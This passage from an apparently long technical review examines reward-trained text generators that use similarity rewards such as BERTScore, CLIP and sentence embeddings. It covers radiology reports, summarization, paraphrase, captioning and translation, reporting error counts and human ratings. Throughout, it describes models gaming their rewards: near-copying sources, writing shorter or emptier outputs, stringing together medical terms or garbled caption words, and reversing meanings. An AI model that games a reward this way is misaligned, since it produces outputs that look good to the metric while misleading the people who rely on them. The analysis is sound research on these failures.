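The researchers measured factual accuracy by running CheXbert, a network that lists the conditions a report mentions, on each generated report and on the radiologist's. They compared the results for five conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (edema), fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and lung tissue filled with something other than air (consolidation). Recall is the share of the radiologists' findings that also appear in the generated reports, and precision is the share of the generated findings that also appear in the radiologists'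 reports.

The radiologists' reports contain 2,713 such findings, so we can convert recall $R$ and precision $P$ into numbers of errors:

$$\text{missed} = 2713\,(1-R), \qquad \text{false} = 2713\,R\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

The last two columns of the table are calculated this way and rounded to the nearest ten. They agree with the accuracies that Miura and colleagues report.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Missed findings | False findings |
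|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 48.9 | 41.1 | 76.5 | 1,600 | 1,170 |
| CIDEr | 50.0 | 51.3 | 76.9 | 1,320 | 1,390 |
| BERTScore | 46.3 | 67.5 | 74.4 | 880 | 2,120 |
| BERTScore and entities | 46.3 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 730 | 2,300 |
| BERTScore and entailment | 50.3 | 65.1 | 77.1 | 950 | 1,750 |

Training on BERTScore cut missed findings by almost half but raised false findings by about 80%. CheXbert's $F$, the usual summary figure, rose from 44.7 to 54.9, which gives no sign of the increase in false findings.

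BERTScore training reduced missed findings by about 720 and increased false ones by about 960, so these reports are better only if a false finding does less than three quarters as much harm as a missed one.

The likelihood version had half as much training as the others, which might explain some of the difference. But the CIDEr version, which had the full amount, produced about 730 fewer false findings and 440 more missed findings than the BERTScore version.

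This pattern fits the earlier example of the minister's resignation, in which a wrong name scored higher than no name. A report that mentions a pleural effusion shares vocabulary with most reports on sick patients, so including a doubtful finding may well score higher than omitting it. Miura and colleagues did not test this explanation. Length may also account for part of the effect, since a longer report can contain more findings of both kinds.

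The increase was also smaller on a second test set of 3,335 reports from a different source, Open-i. False findings rose from about 260 to 330, missed ones fell from about 440 to 350, and precision rose from 44.7 to 47.7. BERTScore training therefore produced more false findings on both test sets, but the share of findings that were false rose on the first and fell on Open-i. A finding counts as false here if CheXbert did not find the condition in the radiologist's report, though CheXbert makes mistakes and radiologists leave things out.

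### Rewards for entities and entailment

Miura and colleagues designed two rewards for factual accuracy and combined each with BERTScore, weighting each part 0.495. The *entity reward* uses a program to find the words for body parts and observations in the generated and reference reports, then takes the $F$ score of the matches.

The entity reward can fail badly on negation. In one example, the radiologist states that there is no left pleural effusion, but the generated report states that the left-sided effusion has grown. Both reports contain "pleural" and "effusion", so the reward counts two correct matches.

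The *entailment reward* adds a check for contradictions. For each entity, the program takes the sentence that contains it and uses BERTScore to find the most similar sentence in the other report. A network trained for natural language inference then compares the two sentences. If they contradict each other, the entity scores zero, which removes both matches in the example. An entity without an exact match can still score if the other report's sentence implies the sentence that contains the entity.

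A natural language inference model trained on other medical text correctly labeled only 53.3% of sentence pairs from X-ray reports. Adding 6,000 automatically labeled pairs from such reports to its training data raised its accuracy to 77.8%.

Adding the entity reward to BERTScore made the network mention still more conditions, true and false. Adding the entailment reward removed about 380 false findings but led to 70 more missed ones, and accuracy rose from 74.4% to 77.1%. Because the two versions differ only in the reward, this is the best evidence that a reward can supply something similarity leaves out. Miura and colleagues also compared the scores with CheXbert's accuracy on individual reports from the BERTScore-trained network. The rank correlation was 0.155 for BERTScore and 0.255 for the entailment reward, so even the better score was only weakly related to accuracy.

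Accuracy can rise because a system reports a condition less often, as happened with consolidation, the rarest of the five conditions. The published precision and recall imply that the BERTScore version reported consolidation in about 277 patients and was right about 29 of them. With the entailment reward, the system reported it in only about 26 patients and was right about 5. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 92.6%, but a system that never reported consolidation would have reached 93.3%.

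Neither version handled uncertainty well. In one case, the radiologist wrote that mild edema "cannot be excluded". The BERTScore version generated a report of no edema, and the version with the entailment reward generated a report of mild edema.

### A graph of clinical findings

Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, replaced the entity matching with a comparison of graphs. They used RadGraph, a set of 500 X-ray reports in which radiologists marked each body part and observation. The radiologists labeled each observation as definitely present, definitely absent or uncertain, and linked the marked words with relations such as "located at". A network trained on these reports turns a new report into the same kind of graph.

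Delbrouck and colleagues tried three rewards, each an $F$ score based on the items that two graphs share. For example, a report might describe an opacity, a whitish area on the image, in a lobe of the lung.

- The simplest reward requires a match on the word and its label, so "opacity, definitely present" matches but "opacity, definitely absent" does not.
- The intermediate reward also requires agreement on whether the word has any link at all.
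- The strictest reward requires the exact link, here that the opacity is located at the lobe.

The intermediate reward worked best. On the MIMIC-CXR test set, it raised CheXbert's $F$ from 44.8 to 62.2, compared with 56.7 for Miura and colleagues' entailment reward. The two groups' networks differed but had almost the same $F$ after likelihood training. With the strictest reward, $F$ reached only 51.4. Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that this reward was too strict, because only 20.4% of the links in the generated reports received credit and partly correct links received none.

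With the intermediate reward, precision on observations marked as present rose from 26.6% to 33.6%, and recall rose from 15.7% to 29.8%. Rewarding facts can therefore increase the number of findings in a report without making them less reliable. But recall on uncertain findings fell from 3% to zero, and 30% of the words marked as uncertain in the radiologists' reports were marked as definitely present or absent in the generated ones.

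All three versions gave BERTScore a weight of 0.495 and none used BERTScore alone, so the experiment cannot isolate its contribution. Delbrouck and colleagues kept it for grammar because, they say, rewarding entities alone encourages strings of medical terms such as "pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis". *REVA-PO* (2026) describes the same problem with RadGraph's $F$ as the reward. The $F$ score rose, but the reports did worse on other measures, including clinical ones, than reports from a model trained with BLEU as the reward.

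*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) points out another way rewards for facts can fail. A system penalized for naming objects that are not in a picture can avoid the penalty by naming fewer objects. The paper suggests BERTScore as an optional addition when reference captions are available.

A graph-based reward can also score a correct paraphrase too low. *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023) compares a RadGraph reward with the cosine between embeddings from CXR-BERT, a network trained on X-ray reports. For a reworded but correct sentence, the cosine was almost as high as for an identical one, while the RadGraph reward was lower than for some sentences with errors. The comparison covers only a few chosen sentences, but it shows why researchers might want both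 kinds of reward.

### What radiologists preferred

Miura and colleagues showed two radiologists the original reports for 100 patients, alongside reports generated by the BERTScore version and by R2Gen, an earlier system trained to maximize likelihood. For each patient, the radiologists decided which generated report was factually closer to the original. They chose the BERTScore version in 36.5% of cases and R2Gen in 12.0%, and saw no difference in 51.5%. Many of the patients had nothing wrong with them, so both systems wrote similar reports for them.

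Only part of the radiologists' clear preference can be due to the reward. CheXbert's $F$ was 34.6 for R2Gen, 44.7 for the new network after likelihood training and 54.9 after BERTScore training, so about half of the improvement on that measure came before the network was trained on any reward. The radiologists did not compare the likelihood and BERTScore versions of the same network, and they did not rate the versions trained with rewards for facts.

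In the study by Delbrouck and colleagues, two radiologists compared reports generated for up to 100 X-rays by a system trained with the intermediate graph reward and one trained with Miura and colleagues' entailment reward. They rated correctness, completeness and internal contradictions on a scale from −2 to 2. Both preferred the graph version on average, though not consistently. Both rewards included BERTScore, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect either.

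### Sentence similarity in newer models

In a more recent experiment with larger models, Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (*SDR*, 2026) split each report into sentences and embedded each sentence separately. Their main reward works much like BERTScore but matches whole sentences instead of word pieces.

They used GRPO and two collections of X-ray reports to train three models that read images and text. As a control for the extra training, they also trained each model with GRPO on a reward for correct formatting alone.

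BERTScore rose compared with the control in all six combinations of model and collection. CheXbert's $F$ rose in five and RadGraph's $F$ in four. Most gains were small. On one collection, the average over the three models rose from 0.692 to 0.718 for CheXbert and from 0.239 to 0.254 for RadGraph.

Similarity and factual accuracy usually rose together, but higher similarity does not guarantee more accurate text. The exceptions all involve the smallest model, with two billion parameters. On one collection, its BERTScore rose from 0.342 to 0.367 while its RadGraph $F$ fell from 0.251 to 0.224. On the other, its BERTScore rose slightly while both measures of factual accuracy fell.

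These results are evidence against the idea that similarity rewards generally make text less factual. But both factuality measures combine precision and recall, so they can rise even when the text contains more false statements. In Miura and colleagues' work, the combined score rose by ten points while false findings nearly doubled, and the same could have happened here.

### Reconstructing a text from a model's activations

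Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared BERTScore with rewards based on question answering. In their task, a language model reads a short text, and a second network tries to reconstruct the text from one of the first model's activations, a single vector of internal values. They trained the second network with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO takes a better and a worse output for the same input and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, compared with the network before DPO.

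For each text, eight reconstructions were sampled, and a reward was used to pick a better and a worse one. For the gist reward, a language model answers a question about the text's overall meaning from the reconstruction alone, and a language-model judge scores the answer against the original. The detail reward works the same way but uses a more specific question. The table gives results on 1,560 test texts after one round of training.

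| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore brought no improvement, even in BERTScore itself. The losses in gist and detail are too small to count as harm. When Zhao and colleagues repeated training with their main reward from five random starting points, the gains varied by about 0.01, which is more than either loss. Because BERTScore did not rise, the experiment cannot show how raising it would affect factual accuracy.

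In the other two rows, reconstructions that supported better answers had a much lower BERTScore, so BERTScore would have ranked the improved networks below the one they started from. This mismatch occurred even though the embeddings came from a network trained on natural language inference.

The comparison favors the question-based rewards because the same models supplied the reward and measured the result. The questions also test only whether a reader can recover true information, so a reconstruction can pass while adding false information that no question covers. The overlap of names and numbers with the original, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.232 to 0.201 with the gist reward and to 0.219 with the detail reward.

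A similar weakness appeared in a test on short patient summaries after four rounds of training on gist, detail, and names and numbers together. The score for recovering the patient's main complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51, but the share of reconstructions that gave the patient's age to within two years fell from 49% to 27%, counting a missing age as wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happened because their rewards rarely concerned such details.

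### A reward for support from the source

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a summarizer with a reward that did not use the reference summary. They rewarded it when an inference network classified the summary as entailed by the article, and penalized it for drifting from the original model. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the share of summaries that raters found fully supported by the article rose from 27.3% to 56.6%, and the share that captured the important information rose from 61.6% to 78.0%. However, the summaries lost some detail, became about 18% shorter, and fell in ROUGE-1 from 45.32 to 41.77. In a version with a stronger penalty, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classification had changed during training and found that 27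 had lost a detail such as a place or a time. A much smaller model gamed the reward by writing summaries half as long as the references. But the references were a poor standard of accuracy, since raters found only 23.6% of them fully supported, fewer than the summaries from the model before reward training. XSum's references are the articles' own opening sentences, which often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. On data like this, even a similarity reward that detected every departure from the reference would train a summarizer to add claims its source does not support.

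## What happens when the output is compared with its own source?

A reward that compares the output with its source needs no reference, so researchers can train on any collection of sentences. It also avoids the problem with XSum, where references contain claims that the article does not support. But an exact copy of the source scores highest, so researchers also reward other properties, such as fluency, a target length or new wording. Human raters liked several of the resulting systems, but much of the improvement came from the added rewards.

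### Why copying scores highest

If $g(x)$ is the embedding of the source $x$, the cosine between a copy and the source is

$$\text{sim}(x,x) = \frac{g(x)^\top g(x)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert^2} = 1,$$

and no output can score higher. BERTScore has the same maximum, because every word piece in a copy matches itself. A generator can't copy a reference, which it never sees, but it does see the source.

Many generators also start out nearly copying their input. Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that 73% of the words in professional simplifications of news sentences come from the original sentence. A network trained on such pairs to maximize likelihood therefore often repeats the source or changes it very little. Hyun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization*,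 found that BART, before any training on summaries, returned 82% of input sentences unchanged.

If a model already copies its source $x$, self-critical training on similarity alone would keep it copying. The greedy output scores 1, so a sample $y$ gets the weight $\text{sim}(y,x) - 1$. This weight is never positive, so training makes every real rewrite less probable.

One way to avoid this is to change the text used for comparison. *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) selects important sentences from the source documents and uses them as a substitute reference. The best-scoring output is then a copy of those sentences, which is a usable summary. Another way is to stop rewarding similarity beyond a certain level. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite sentences so that they are hard to translate. An early version of the reward kept rising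 as similarity approached 1, and the researchers replaced it to avoid pushing the model to "almost copy the input".

Chen and Eger found that BERTScore often ranks a false near-copy above a true paraphrase. This matters more when training compares the output with its source than when it uses a reference, because a system that edits its source routinely produces near-copies, and a single bad edit can reverse the meaning.

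### Limits on length

In sentence compression, a system shortens a sentence by deleting words. In *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim trained a small network to label each token "keep" or "discard". The reward was the unweighted average of three scores: the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the source and the output, a language model's estimate of fluency, and a score for length. For each sentence, they sampled 100 sets of labels and trained on the one with the highest reward. With few samples, the network tended to keep just the first words of the sentence.

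The length score is a bell curve around a target $\mu$, with a standard deviation of $0.4\mu$. As a fraction of its maximum, an output of length $\ell$ gets

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\,(0.4\mu)^2}\right).$$

When the target is 11 tokens, a copy of a 33-token sentence scores almost zero. But one of the three models had a target of 75% of the source length, so a copy still scores 71% of the maximum. This weaker penalty was evidently enough, since the model's outputs averaged 78% of the source length on one test set and 76% on another.

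Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues compared the network with a search that tries 2,000 versions of each sentence to maximize the same similarity and fluency scores at a fixed length. On 1,000 news sentences, the network's choice of words agreed better with the reference compressions than the search's did ($F$ of 0.711 compared with 0.637). On another test set, the search had the higher ROUGE-L (24.16 compared with 22.14). The search reached higher similarity and fluency scores even on data where its outputs matched the references less well. Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match the evaluation metrics, though the search's fixed length may also have put it at a disadvantage.

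Nobody rated these outputs, but the printed examples include serious errors. The search turned "Laurie had a passion and a warmth for people rather than the state" into "Laurie had a passion and warmth for the state," which uses only words from the source but reverses its meaning. The trained network handled that sentence correctly, but it cut another off after "33.1", losing the words that show the figure is a percentage of men. The researchers estimate that 6% of the network's outputs contain a wrongly split or merged word.

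When Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues replaced the cosine with an entailment score, agreement with the references on 280 development examples fell from 0.624 to 0.564. Entailment might seem a better safeguard against reversed meanings, but it does not require an output to be complete, since a sentence implies many of its own fragments. This may explain the lower agreement. *Right at My Level* (2026), on simplifying text for language learners, uses entailment to reward preserved meaning, alongside rewards for vocabulary level and coherence.

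Hyun and colleagues let their system write new words as well as delete old ones. Their reward gave equal weight to similarity to the source, fluency, and closeness to a requested length $l$. The length reward was $e^{-|\ell-l|/10}$, where $\ell$ is the output length. With a 30-word sentence and a 10-word target, a copy scores 0.14 and a summary of the right length scores 1. The trained system's summaries had a similarity of about 0.90 to their sources on a separate Sentence-BERT measure, so copying the 30-word sentence would have gained roughly 0.1 in similarity and lost 0.86 in length reward.

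The system also learned to summarize the same sentence at several lengths. A poor summary received a small extra reward for resembling a better one of a different length. For 10-word summaries, reward training raised ROUGE-L from 22.95 to 27.12.

Three native speakers then compared its summaries of 100 sentences with those of two earlier systems. The table shows the new system's wins, ties and losses by majority vote.

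| Compared with | Preserved content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| A search that selects words from the source | 52 / 31 / 17 | 32 / 58 / 10 |
| A network trained on such a search's outputs | 69 / 4 / 27 | 69 / 10 / 21 |

These preferences are clear but do not show that the similarity reward was responsible, because both earlier systems also relied on similarity to the source. The new system may have done better because it was free to write new words, which about half of its summaries contained. In one example, the source reports that the Israeli prime minister Shimon Peres was confident a ceasefire in Lebanon would hold, which the search reduced to "israeli prime minister shimon peres confident in syria".

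The raters also disagreed with the automatic fluency score, which was higher for the search (0.914) than for the new system (0.886). They preferred the new system's fluency in 32 cases and the search's in 10.

### A reward for simpler wording

Zhang and Lapata combined three rewards to train a text simplifier. They measured simplicity with SARI, which gives credit for adding, keeping and deleting the same words as a reference simplification, and gave it a weight of 1. Fluency had a weight of 0.5. They measured how well the output kept the source's meaning by the cosine similarity between the two, which had a weight of only 0.25.

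On Newsela, a collection of news articles that editors rewrote for children, SARI rose from 24.12 after likelihood training to 27.37 after reward training. Crowd workers rated 100 sentences from 1 to 5.

| System | Fluency | Preserved meaning | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 3.63 | 2.99 | 2.56 |
| Reward training | 3.65 | 2.94 | 3.10 |
| Older translation-based system | 3.56 | 3.58 | 2.09 |
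| Editors' simplifications | 3.90 | 2.81 | 3.42 |

Raters judged the sentences simpler after reward training, with almost no loss of meaning. The system simplified mainly by deleting more. Average output length fell from 17.0 to 14.2 tokens, and deletions per sentence rose from 6.0 to 8.5. The similarity reward may have kept the system from deleting something essential, but Zhang and Lapata did not train a version without it.

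The ratings for meaning are biased towards copying, as the similarity reward is. The older system changed very little and got the best rating for preserved meaning but the worst for simplicity. The editors' versions scored lower on meaning than the output of either trained network, because good simplifications leave things out. A high rating for preserved meaning therefore doesn't always mean a better simplification.

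Zhang and Lapata protected names separately, replacing each with a numbered placeholder before training and restoring the original afterwards, which failed in only about 2% of cases on their development data. Other words were not protected this way, and in one output, people "so burdened by the past" became "so sicker by the past". They acknowledge that the system sometimes chose words that fit the surrounding text but were poor substitutes for the original. Mixing in predictions from a second network trained on word substitutions raised the rating for meaning to 3.07 and slightly lowered the rating for simplicity to 3.04.

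*Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) adds an explicit penalty for copying. It uses SARI, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the main reward and subtracts 0.5 if the output is identical to the source but the reference is not. A model can avoid this penalty by changing one word, so discouraging near-copies still depends on SARI.

### A reward for new wording

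Copying is an even greater problem in paraphrase, where the output should have the same meaning and about the same length as the source. A length limit does not help. Siddique, Oymak and Hristidis (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the reward

$$0.4 \times \text{similarity} + 0.3 \times \text{fluency} + 0.3 \times \text{diversity},$$

where diversity is 1 minus the BLEU overlap with the source. They also set the similarity term to zero when the cosine was above 0.98 or below 0.3.

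Their published averages show why the upper limit on similarity matters. The starting network had a fluency of 0.72 and a total reward of 0.497. A copy of an equally fluent source would have a similarity of 1 and a diversity of 0. Without the limit, its reward would be $0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.72 = 0.616$, so copying would have been an easy early improvement even with a reward for diversity. With the limit, the copy's reward is only 0.216. The trained system reached a reward of 0.768.

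Raters scored 300 paraphrases of Quora questions from 1 to 5. The strongest competitor was the search method in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing by Simulated Annealing* (2019), which also aims for similarity, fluency and different wording. The automatic scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Quality | Search, automatic | Trained system, automatic | Search, raters | Trained system, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
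| Similarity | 0.68 | 0.81 | 3.89 | 4.09 |
| Fluency | 0.72 | 0.95 | 4.35 | 4.42 |
| Diversity | 0.25 | 0.53 | 2.96 | 3.27 |

The raters preferred the trained system on all three qualities, but its lead was much smaller in their ratings than in the automatic scores. In fluency, it led by 0.23 on the automatic scale, almost a quarter of the range, and by 0.07 points on the raters' scale, about 2% of the range. The larger lead in the automatic scores is not surprising, because Siddique and colleagues trained their system on them.

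Rewarding a system for using different words from the source can encourage it to change words that the meaning depends on. When asked to paraphrase a question about the best shampoo for dandruff, the search method replaced "dandruff" with "oily skin". The trained system kept "dandruff", but in another example it changed a question about the reasons for war into one about the main reason.

### A reference in another language

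Dou, Kumar and Tsvetkov (2020), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Summarization*, trained systems to summarize English articles in Chinese or German. They had no human-written summaries in those languages, so they rewarded similarity between the output and the English reference summary. The reference is in the same language as the source article but is a separate text. The system sees only the article, so it can't reach the maximum reward by copying or translating its input.

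The score was the cosine between sentence embeddings. The embedding model was trained on translated sentence pairs, so it places texts in both languages in the same vector space. Training used a mixed loss with a reward weight of about 0.998. With this reward, ROUGE-L for Chinese rose from 38.74 to 39.29, compared with 38.98 when ROUGE-L itself was the reward. The ROUGE reward was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to compute it against machine translations of the references.

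Three people compared 50 pairs of summaries from before and after reward training. Each cell gives the percentages of votes for the reward-trained system, the starting system and a tie.

| Reward | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 25.3 / 15.3 / 59.3 | 13.3 / 17.3 / 69.3 |
| Cross-lingual similarity | 36.0 / 31.3 / 32.7 | 37.3 / 28.7 / 34.0 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the similarity reward improved both qualities. But three judges rating 50 pairs give 150 votes, which puts the similarity reward ahead by 54 votes to 47 on relevance and 56 to 43 on fluency. Even if all the votes were independent, a fair coin would produce splits at least this uneven about half the time for relevance and a fifth of the time for fluency. The ROUGE reward had a larger lead on relevance than the similarity reward did.

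The printed example output is also inaccurate. The reference describes New York as the largest US city to raise the age for buying cigarettes above 18. The system trained on similarity calls it the largest city in the country for buying cigarettes, then refers to the legal drinking age.

### Similarity without the other rewards

Hyun and colleagues retrained their summarizer without some of the rewards. The table gives ROUGE-1 for two target lengths.

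| Rewards | 8 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.54 | 25.01 |
| Fluency and length | 26.31 | 27.82 |
| Similarity and length | 27.28 | 27.99 |
| All three | 29.09 | 29.94 |

The fluency and length rewards alone produced half or more of the total gain, although neither compares the summary with the source. The network had already learned to rebuild sentences from scrambled versions, so it probably kept much of the content even without a similarity reward. Adding that reward contributed another 2.1 to 2.8 points. Replacing the simple sentence vectors with Sentence-BERT added 0.8 more at 10 words, so the quality of the embeddings also matters. Hyun and colleagues never removed the length reward, so the experiment does not show how much the system would have copied without it.

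A dialogue experiment came closer to testing similarity alone. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on about 14,000 recorded exchanges. One of their seven rewards, with a weight of about 0.14, was the similarity between the user's message and the bot's reply, which they hoped would keep the bot on topic. The other rewards included the user's positive sentiment, laughter and long conversations. A penalty kept the bot close to the language model it started from.

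They also trained bots each on a single reward plus the penalty, and had people chat with the bots and rate them on seven-point scales. The bot trained on similarity got the lowest rating for quality, 1.93, and the lowest total across five ratings, 12.43. The bot trained on positive sentiment got the highest on both, 2.47 and 15.40. The margins of error are wide, about 0.3 points for quality, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But there is no sign that the similarity reward achieved its purpose, since its bot ranked fourth of eight on how related its replies were. A reply can be on topic without having the same meaning as the message, and a good answer usually adds something new.

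The penalty for drifting mattered more than any single reward. Without it, a bot trained on the full mix asked a question every turn and filled every reply to the maximum of 30 tokens with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible, cheerful sentences. Jaques and colleagues still found no improvement in rated quality over the model before reward training, which they attribute to the rewards not fully capturing what makes a conversation good.

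Image captioning provides a test with no such penalty. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes a captioner trained to maximize the cosine similarity between the vectors for its caption and the picture, both produced by CLIP, a network trained to match images with texts from the web. A caption can't copy a picture, but it could score highly without being good English.

| Reward | CLIP similarity | CIDEr | Correct image found first |
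|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CLIP | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP and CIDEr | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIP and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

With the CLIP reward alone, the captions' similarity to the images rose, but CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, fell by about 90%. One caption about parked planes ends "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP had never learned to model grammar, so adding words related to the picture could raise the score even if their order made no sense.

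The captions did contain more information. A search program found the right image from them almost twice as often, though that program was a version of CLIP. In a separate test, the captions included 26.4% of the words people used for objects in the pictures, compared with 13.0% after likelihood training.

To repair the grammar, the researchers trained CLIP's text network, with a small classifier on top, to tell human captions from copies damaged by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. The new reward was twice the CLIP similarity plus the classifier's probability that the caption was grammatical. Training with this reward restored much of the lost CIDEr and kept most of the extra detail, and the captions contained 25.5% of the object words.

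Ten people compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the repaired system to one trained on CIDEr by 51.0% to 30.8%, and to likelihood training by 49.0% to 41.8%. The lead over likelihood training could be due to chance. Nobody rated the captions from the CLIP reward alone.

Later work reduced the damage by changing the similarity score. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) reports that training a reward to reject faulty captions lowered the measure of repeated words to 2.6, compared with 11.2 for the CLIP reward, without a separate reward for grammar. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) describes a retrained CLIP score that causes fewer such errors, and adds measures of repetition and grammar to the evaluation.

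## What did the same rewards do in machine translation?

In machine translation, similarity rewards usually brought small gains in both similarity and BLEU, and human raters noticed only some of them. In the main human comparison, Wieting and colleagues (2019) found that raters preferred translations from models trained on similarity to those from models trained on BLEU in three of four languages. But averaged over all four, the ratings were no higher than before reward training. Training on BERTScore never made translations degenerate, as training on two other metrics did, but it changed them very little.

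These rewards should suit translation better than summarization, because good translations of a sentence differ mainly in wording, while good summaries of an article can include different facts. Low similarity to the reference is therefore more likely to mean a mistake in a translation than in a summary.

### Similarity and BLEU as rewards in four languages

Wieting and colleagues translated Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English. For each language, they trained a small network on 208,000 to 284,000 sentence pairs, first with a likelihood loss and then with a loss that combined likelihood and minimum risk training. One version used BLEU as the reward, and another used SIMILE, their metric based on the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, with a length penalty.

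BLEU penalizes only outputs that are shorter than their references. Wieting and colleagues first penalized only outputs that were longer, but training then favored short sentences. Their final version penalizes any difference in length, but only mildly, because a weaker penalty worked slightly better. An output 10% longer than its reference loses about 2.5% of its score.

Translators then rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well each output conveyed the information in the reference. Each table cell lists results for likelihood training, the BLEU reward and the similarity reward, in that order. Similarity is the cosine without the length penalty, multiplied by 100.

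| Language | BLEU | Similarity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 / 27.92 / 28.56 | 76.19 / 76.28 / 77.52 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 1.00 |
| Czech | 17.02 / 17.38 / 17.60 | 67.55 / 67.87 / 68.89 | 0.98 / 0.90 / 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.92 / 17.97 / 18.44 | 69.13 / 69.29 / 70.69 | 1.22 / 1.21 / 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 / 15.10 / 15.47 | 65.97 / 66.53 / 67.76 | 0.98 / 1.03 / 0.78 |

Training on the similarity reward gave the highest BLEU in every language, higher than training on BLEU itself. It also had the highest human rating in German, Czech and Russian. Its lead over the BLEU reward was statistically significant in German and Russian and just short of significant in Czech ($p = 0.06$).

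Part of that lead is there because training on BLEU lowered the ratings. In German, the similarity reward was 0.15 points ahead of the BLEU reward but only 0.07 ahead of likelihood training. The similarity reward was significantly ahead of likelihood training only in Russian. The average rating over the four languages was 1.03 for both likelihood training and the similarity reward, and 1.00 for the BLEU reward.

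All of these ratings are very low. On the translators' scale, 1 means that the topic is the same but the meaning is different, and 2 means that some key information is different. Most of the translations were therefore wrong whatever the reward, so we can learn little from the experiment about systems that already translate well.

The ratings were also noisy. For one sentence, the likelihood version and the similarity version produced the same translation, but one was rated 0 and the other 1. Averaging over 200 sentences removes much of this noise. The sample left out sentences that the two reward-trained versions translated identically, so the differences over a whole test set would be smaller.

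### Repetition in Turkish

For Turkish, the human rating fell from 0.98 to 0.78 while BLEU rose by one point and similarity by 1.8. A researcher choosing by either automatic score would have picked the version that people rated lowest.

Wieting and colleagues found that the Turkish system often repeated itself, much more than the other Turkish versions or the other languages' systems did. They suggest that a similarity reward may need a minimum level of translation quality to work well, since Turkish had the lowest starting BLEU. This is plausible, but Czech started only 2.5 BLEU points higher and did not have the problem.

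The length penalty does not prevent repetition if the repeated words replace others. In one of the printed failures, the reference is "We are talking about the 21st century: servants" and the output is "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants". The output has nine words to the reference's eight, so the penalty removes only about 3% of the score. Repeating "21st century" also moves the average vector towards two of the words that matter most in the reference. The translator gave this output a 1 and the BLEU-trained version's output, which did not repeat the phrase, a 4.

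### Partial credit and faster learning

Before the experiment, Wieting and colleagues argued that BLEU gives too many candidates the same score. They tested this on the German validation data by taking eight candidate translations of each sentence and comparing the scores of every pair. The two candidates had different similarity scores in 99.0% of pairs, but different BLEU scores in only 85.1%. The average gap was also slightly larger for similarity (4.8 points) than for BLEU (4.3 points).

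Fewer ties should mean faster learning. After one pass through the German data, the model trained on similarity had a validation BLEU of 28.10, compared with 27.63 for the model trained on BLEU. Longer candidate lists also helped the similarity reward more than the BLEU reward. Having fewer ties is a good explanation for why similarity training raised BLEU more than BLEU training did, and it does not depend on similarity being a better measure of meaning.

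Some of the gain over likelihood training may not come from the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) describe earlier work in which Choshen and others found that reward training mostly promotes words that already had a fairly high probability. They suggested that the gains may come from a change in the shape of the probability distribution instead of from the reward. Such an effect would probably help both reward-trained versions, so it does not easily explain why similarity beat BLEU.

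Yehudai and colleagues adapted the same code to train on BLEU in the same four languages. With a normal vocabulary, the reward raised BLEU by only 0.17 to 0.60 points. When they cut the English vocabulary to 1,000 word pieces, the reward raised BLEU by 0.83 to 1.59 points, although the final scores were lower than with the normal vocabulary. A sampled output gives information only about the words it contains, so learning is harder when there are tens of thousands of words to choose from. The gain therefore depends on the translation model's design as well as on the reward.

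### Names and numbers improved more than verbs

Wieting and colleagues found that a system trained on a similarity reward translated names and numbers more accurately than one trained on BLEU, which suggests that similarity rewards do not ignore these words. They sorted the words in the test translations by part of speech and calculated an $F$ score for how well each class matched the references. The table shows the similarity-trained system's lead over the BLEU-trained one, in percentage points.

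| Word class | German | Czech | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
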